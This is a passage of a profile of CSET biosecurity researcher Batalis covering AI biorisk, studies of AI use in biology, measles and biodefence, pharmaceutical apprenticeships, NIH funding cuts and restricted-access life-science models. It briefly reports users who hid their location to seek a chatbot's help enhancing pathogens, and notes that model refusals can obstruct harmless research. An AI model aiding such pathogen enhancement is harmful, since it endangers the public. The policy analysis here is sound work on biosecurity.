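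Actual misuse attempts match the 2023 explainer less closely. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, disclosed five such cases in September. The users had hidden which country they were in and wanted Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins. Hiding their location doesn't prove they meant harm, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude everywhere. But they wanted a chatbot's help with enhancement, which Batalis had associated mainly with experts and biological design tools.

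The boundary between the two kinds of AI is also becoming less clear. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, predicts that people will soon ask AI agents biological questions, and the agents will run several specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Batalis said a similar development could open design tools to beginners.

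Those tools have become more capable too. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and reported that some of the viruses worked. Such viruses don't infect people, but the result went well beyond designing single proteins. By October 2026 Kaelber was discussing how to defend against AI-designed viruses in the national-security publication War on the Rocks. Legis1 notes that someone still has to make and test any AI-generated design, so the physical barrier in Batalis's framework remains.

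### Whether AI needs its own controls

Some analysts think these changes justify stronger controls on AI itself. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models already in use raise the danger. They support better benchmarks but say broader measures may be necessary to avoid a catastrophe. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that barriers to bioterrorism will fall faster as AI and biotechnology advance. Controls are also hard to add later because developers can't recall a tool once people have downloaded it. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* cites an investigation by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that rated 13 biological AI tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source.

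Batalis supports pursuing model safeguards, and her options include testing models before release, restricting access and monitoring use. She discussed restricted access again in 2026, in comments on new models. She objects to relying on these measures alone, and open-source tools strengthen her objection. If developers can't control a tool, governments have to depend more on controls on physical steps, such as ordering DNA.

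That reply works only if the physical safeguards are strong. A capable AI system might help the same person with information, design and laboratory problems, weakening several protections at once. The federal screening framework has been in doubt since May 2025, and much of the remaining screening is voluntary. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, takes a similarly broad approach, covering general-purpose AI, biological tools, data and DNA synthesis screening, then detection, response and recovery.

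The second half of Batalis's claim, that attention to AI can hide older gaps, has mixed support. The long uncertainty over DNA synthesis screening shows how an older safeguard can stall while concern about AI grows. But the requirement for federally funded researchers came from an executive order on AI, so concern about AI also helped address an older problem. The signatories of the open letter in GEN cite rapid progress in AI as a reason for urgency, but they describe the evidence on its effects as mixed and say that the case for mandatory screening doesn't depend on it.

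## Research funding, workforce and access to AI models, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, Batalis and two colleagues published their findings on how ordinary biologists were using AI. The year before, pioneers of AI protein design had won a Nobel Prize, while warnings continued that AI could help people make biological weapons.

### How biologists use AI

Batalis wrote CSET's *Exploring AI Methods in Biology Research* with Catherine Aiken, the centre's director of data science and research, and James Dunham, also of CSET. Experts at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, helped them choose ten areas of biology, including neuroscience, cancer research and protein structure prediction.

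The team searched CSET's large collection of scholarly papers, in which computer models had already scored each paper for its field and predicted whether it concerned AI. They added keywords and medical index terms where the scores were not enough. They then matched the tasks and methods mentioned in each title and abstract to a standard list. A task is the goal of the research, such as predicting whether a protein will dissolve, and a method is the AI technique used.

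The search found more than 29,000 papers from 2010 to 2024. Throughout that period, the most common tasks were classification (sorting data into groups), diagnosis, and segmentation (dividing an image into meaningful parts), but the methods changed. Convolutional neural networks, a type of program well suited to images, were rare before 2015 and became the most frequently mentioned method afterwards.

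The team also narrowed thousands of clusters of related papers to about 100 that had a high share of AI research and were likely to grow quickly. Clusters in cell biology and inflammation often used AI to analyse images. Those in protein structure prediction used a lot of AI but little image analysis, because their data are mostly sequences and measurements. Because the team selected clusters for heavy AI use, it could show where AI was used most but not what was typical of biology.

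Batalis and her colleagues concluded that researchers mostly use AI to make incremental progress on old problems. The ranking of tasks supports this, although it partly reflects the choice of fields, several of which rely on medical images. The ranking is a poor measure of danger, since one harmful project could matter more than thousands of routine ones. The data end in 2024, and *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Washington security nonprofit NTI, reports that AI agents can now write and run biological software from a researcher's general instructions.

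In *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (2026), Aiken, Batalis and Greg Tananbaum argued that researchers were adopting AI too hastily. Tananbaum heads the Open Research Community Accelerator, a nonprofit that held a workshop on the subject with CSET in 2025. The three cited a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training. Among American respondents, 22% expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

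They blamed some of the haste on pressure to publish and on funders who favour AI projects. They were also describing their own workplace, CSET, where staff now spend days or weeks on data work that once took months. People there still decide which data to include and check the results. This human judgment matters because users often can't see an AI system's limitations as easily as they can in structural biology, the field in which Batalis trained. AI can predict a protein's shape quickly, but structural biologists know to assume that every structure is wrong in some way.

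The article proposed regular discussions led by scientists and more research on how well AI performs scientific tasks. It left the standards to be settled in those discussions. That may be too slow, because a rise of 21 percentage points in a year suggests that many habits will form before scientists agree on rules.

### Measles as a test of biodefence

Nine days after the study of biology papers came out, Batalis published *America's response to measles is eroding its ability to deter biological attacks* (2025) in Defense One. A measles outbreak had begun in late January and by early April had killed three people, as many as measles had killed in the United States in the previous 24 years. By 25 April there were nearly 900 confirmed cases in 25 states.

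Her argument depends on "deterrence by denial", the idea that strong defences discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed. A country that can quickly detect, contain and treat an outbreak is a less attractive target. But according to the Defense Department's review of biodefence, these abilities deter attackers only if they are "properly messaged and demonstrated". Measles should have been an easy demonstration, because the United States eliminated the disease in 2000 and already has the vaccine.

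Batalis wrote that the federal government cut funding for health workers in Lubbock, Texas, while they were fighting the measles outbreak. More than 50 measles clinics in Dallas closed after the government withdrew funding. The Department of Health and Human Services eliminated thousands of jobs, including those of infectious-disease experts, and a ban on external communications stopped the CDC from issuing updates during critical early weeks.

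She also criticised Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, for playing down the vaccine before acknowledging that it was the best protection. Kennedy had suggested treating measles with vitamin A, and Texas hospitals were treating children poisoned by too much of it. Batalis feared that the success of such misinformation would encourage hostile states to spread more of it during an outbreak.

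Batalis acknowledged that experts disagree about deterrence by denial, but argued that even if the strategy is imperfect, publicly dismantling defences is worse. Her argument is persuasive about preparedness, because the same health workers and data systems would have to respond to an attack. Her claim about deterrence is harder to support, because she gave no evidence that a potential attacker had drawn any conclusion from the measles outbreak. Measles is also an imperfect test because it spreads mainly among people who have refused or missed a vaccine, whereas a new pathogen would test whether the country could develop and produce one.

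### Apprenticeships in drug manufacturing

Making vaccines and drugs also takes trained technicians, and in August 2025 Batalis returned to North Carolina's efforts to find them. She, lead author Luke Koslosky, who works on workforce policy at CSET, and their colleagues studied the North Carolina Life Sciences Apprenticeship Consortium, a group of companies, colleges and nonprofits. NCBiotech, which had hosted Batalis's fellowship, led the coalition that proposed the consortium. In 2022 the coalition won $25 million in federal money for the consortium and other workforce projects.

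A registered apprenticeship combines paid work with classes, typically at least 144 hours of them a year, and ends in a nationally recognised credential. Most American apprentices work in construction and the skilled trades. The consortium chose manufacturing technicians because they don't need a degree and do similar work at different companies. Each company registers its own programme with the state, but the members share recruitment, materials and an administrator.

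Participants first take BioWork, an existing community-college course in basic manufacturing skills, where they can learn early if they dislike wearing protective equipment or working with chemicals. Those who enjoy the work can go on to an apprenticeship or apply directly for an entry-level job, so the course can also add workers who never become apprentices.

The CSET team interviewed six people who had helped develop the consortium and one former apprentice from a separate company programme. From these conversations it drew eight lessons:

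| Phase | Lessons for organisers |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Measure the shortage of workers; check that apprenticeships suit the job; find existing resources and partners |
| Design | Choose who will run the programme; involve employers; decide whether to offer a preparatory course |
| Implementation | Assign the right people within each company; recruit widely |

The practical advice is that organisers should look first for an occupation already registered with the Department of Labor, because registering a new one takes much more time and money. They should also seek several sources of funding, so that losing one grant does not end the programme. Finding the right company representatives was harder than the consortium's organisers expected. At first they needed people senior enough to commit money, and later people who knew the company's daily operations. Rapid growth had already overwhelmed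 many of the companies' recruitment staff.

The former apprentice left early because she could earn more doing the same job as a regular employee. Her managers still considered the apprenticeship a success, since they had gained a trained worker. Completion rates alone would therefore be a poor measure of whether such programmes work.

Koslosky and colleagues conducted the interviews before the consortium had recruited its first apprentices, so they could explain how to set up a programme but could not determine whether its graduates would stay in the industry or earn more. By September 2024 the consortium had 14 member companies and had given 214 people preparatory training. NCBiotech's *Focus on National Apprenticeship Day*, apparently a later count, lists 12 employers and more than 254 BioWork awards. The model may be hard to copy in states that lack an established training course and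 an organisation as well connected as NCBiotech.

### Cuts to research funding

Batalis also discussed the Trump administration's budget proposals for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH is the main federal funder of medical research, and Congress makes the final decision on its budget. According to ITIF's *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026), the administration tried to cut NIH funding by 40% for fiscal year 2026, then proposed a 12% cut for 2027. The later proposal would also end funding for three NIH institutes, including the Fogarty International Center. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump wants to cut NIH. What future medicines will your family lose?* (2026) puts the 2027 cut at 10.8% on a comparable basis, from about $46.5 billion to $41.5 billion.

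On 3 September 2025 Batalis argued in The National Interest that the proposed cuts threatened safety as well as science. According to CSET's notice of the article, *Federal Funding Cuts Threaten US Biosafety* (2025), she warned that the cuts would weaken the oversight and resources that protect scientists and the public from accidents and biological threats. The article extended the warning about money and staff in her 2023 comment to the White House.

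In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The impact of DOGE's funding cuts on biomedical research* (2025), former NIH director Monica Bertagnolli described how NIH pays for research. Scientists apply for money to cover salaries, supplies and equipment. Separate overhead payments cover shared costs such as building maintenance and the committees that oversee research. A cut to overhead can therefore weaken oversight while the experiments continue.

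The American Society for Microbiology similarly argued in a July 2025 letter that biosafety and biosecurity systems need continued federal investment. Its members have an obvious interest in research funding, though the point can still be right. A better objection is that cancelling research also removes some of the risk. Batalis's argument is strongest when safety budgets shrink faster than the work they are supposed to make safe, and weaker when whole projects close safely.

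Batalis made the economic case for NIH in *Barron's* on 5 May 2026, with Katherine Quinn and Rebecca Gelles, another CSET colleague. CSET's notice, *Government-Funded Research Seeds Entire Industries. What Would Be Lost Without It* (2026), summarises their argument that NIH-backed research is a foundation for new medicines, the growth of biotechnology and American competitiveness.

The three had already written CSET's August 2025 introduction to its patent clusters, which group related patents by their citations and similar text. CSET's *The NIH's Impact on Research and Innovation* uses these clusters to trace where NIH-funded research leads. It reports that NIH funding has directly produced more than 84,000 US patents and that 39% of patent clusters cite areas of research that NIH funds.

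The second figure is broader because counting by cluster captures connections that a patent-by-patent count would miss. Many patents cite no scientific papers. The figure is also looser, because a citation to an area that NIH funds doesn't prove that NIH paid for the particular discovery, or that nobody else would have. Neither figure shows the effect of a cut of about a tenth, which depends on which grants are lost.

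Industry pays for about two-thirds of American biomedical research and development, as supporters of the cuts point out. If companies replaced the lost public money, taxpayers could save money with little harm to medicine. The Schaeffer Center, a health-policy centre at the University of Southern California, replies that companies spend mainly on development, where they can recover their investment. The public pays for most basic research because its discoveries are hard to patent, and the centre says that private investment rises with NIH spending. This is a good reason to doubt that industry would fill the gap, though it doesn't establish how large the NIH budget should be.

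In February 2026, Batalis and Ali Crawford published a CSET post on prize competitions and the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. CSET says the mission aims to open large federal datasets and encourage companies to take part. Batalis and Crawford used recent scientific competitions to suggest how prizes could help. Prizes pay for results, but competitors usually have to cover their costs first, so prizes are a better supplement to grants than a replacement.

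### Who can use the most capable models

Batalis and Venkatram wrote again about AI and biosecurity in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 10 December 2025. According to CSET's notice, *Use all the tools of the trade* (2025), they discussed the promise of new scientific tools and the need for stronger safeguards that can adapt to them. The article's subtitle is a call for a foundation for "the next era of biosecurity", and its approach is consistent with the layered safeguards Batalis proposed a year earlier.

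In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, but offered it only to approved customers. That month Anthropic also restricted access to Claude Mythos, which its partners used to find and repair security flaws in software. Nikita Ostrovsky interviewed Batalis about the trend toward restricted access for TIME, in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026).

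OpenAI designed GPT-Rosalind to reason better about subjects such as biochemistry and genomics, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The company hoped it would speed up some of the slowest analytical work in research. Only organisations based in the United States could apply for access at launch, according to Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI starts offering a biology tuned AI LLM model* (2026). An organisation needs an eligibility review and approval before it can connect other software to the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind* page.

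Trusted access can give approved biologists more freedom by letting a company relax its refusals for customers it has checked. Companies had previously blocked many sensitive biology questions for everyone, and people NTI interviewed suggested that safeguards often obstruct harmless research. James Diggans of the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience told TIME that the refusals were frustrating but that he thought they were right.

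Researchers who are not approved to use the stronger AI models have to use weaker ones. Batalis told TIME that it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside American institutions, which makes the system potentially unfair to scientists abroad. DNA companies have a similar problem when they check customers. Limiting foreign scientists' access also creates a security risk, because outbreaks can begin anywhere and foreign laboratories may be the first to study them.

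She also said in the article, which Jaano Junction republished, that people are known to want to carry out cyberattacks and do carry them out, but "we just don't have that same sample size with the biological risks." Diggans added that testers can see whether a model breaks into a computer system. Biological research takes longer and has many stages, so it is harder to tell how much harm a public release of GPT-Rosalind would cause.

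The danger could be large even though few cases are known, because some attempts may go undetected and one success could be disastrous. The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, after the interview, are further evidence of interest in misuse but are far too few to estimate how common it is. Restricting a biological model therefore has an uncertain benefit, and some of the harm to excluded scientists is immediate.

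Restrictions may also last only briefly. TIME cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-source models trail the best restricted ones by three to seven months. If the same lag applied in biology, models comparable to GPT-Rosalind would have become available to download between July and November 2026. The delay could still give governments and companies time to strengthen other protections, such as DNA synthesis screening.

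### Position in late 2026

In August 2026, CSET listed Batalis as a research fellow, the position she has held since she joined. Her focus was still AI and the life sciences. Neither she nor CSET appears to have announced a change since then.
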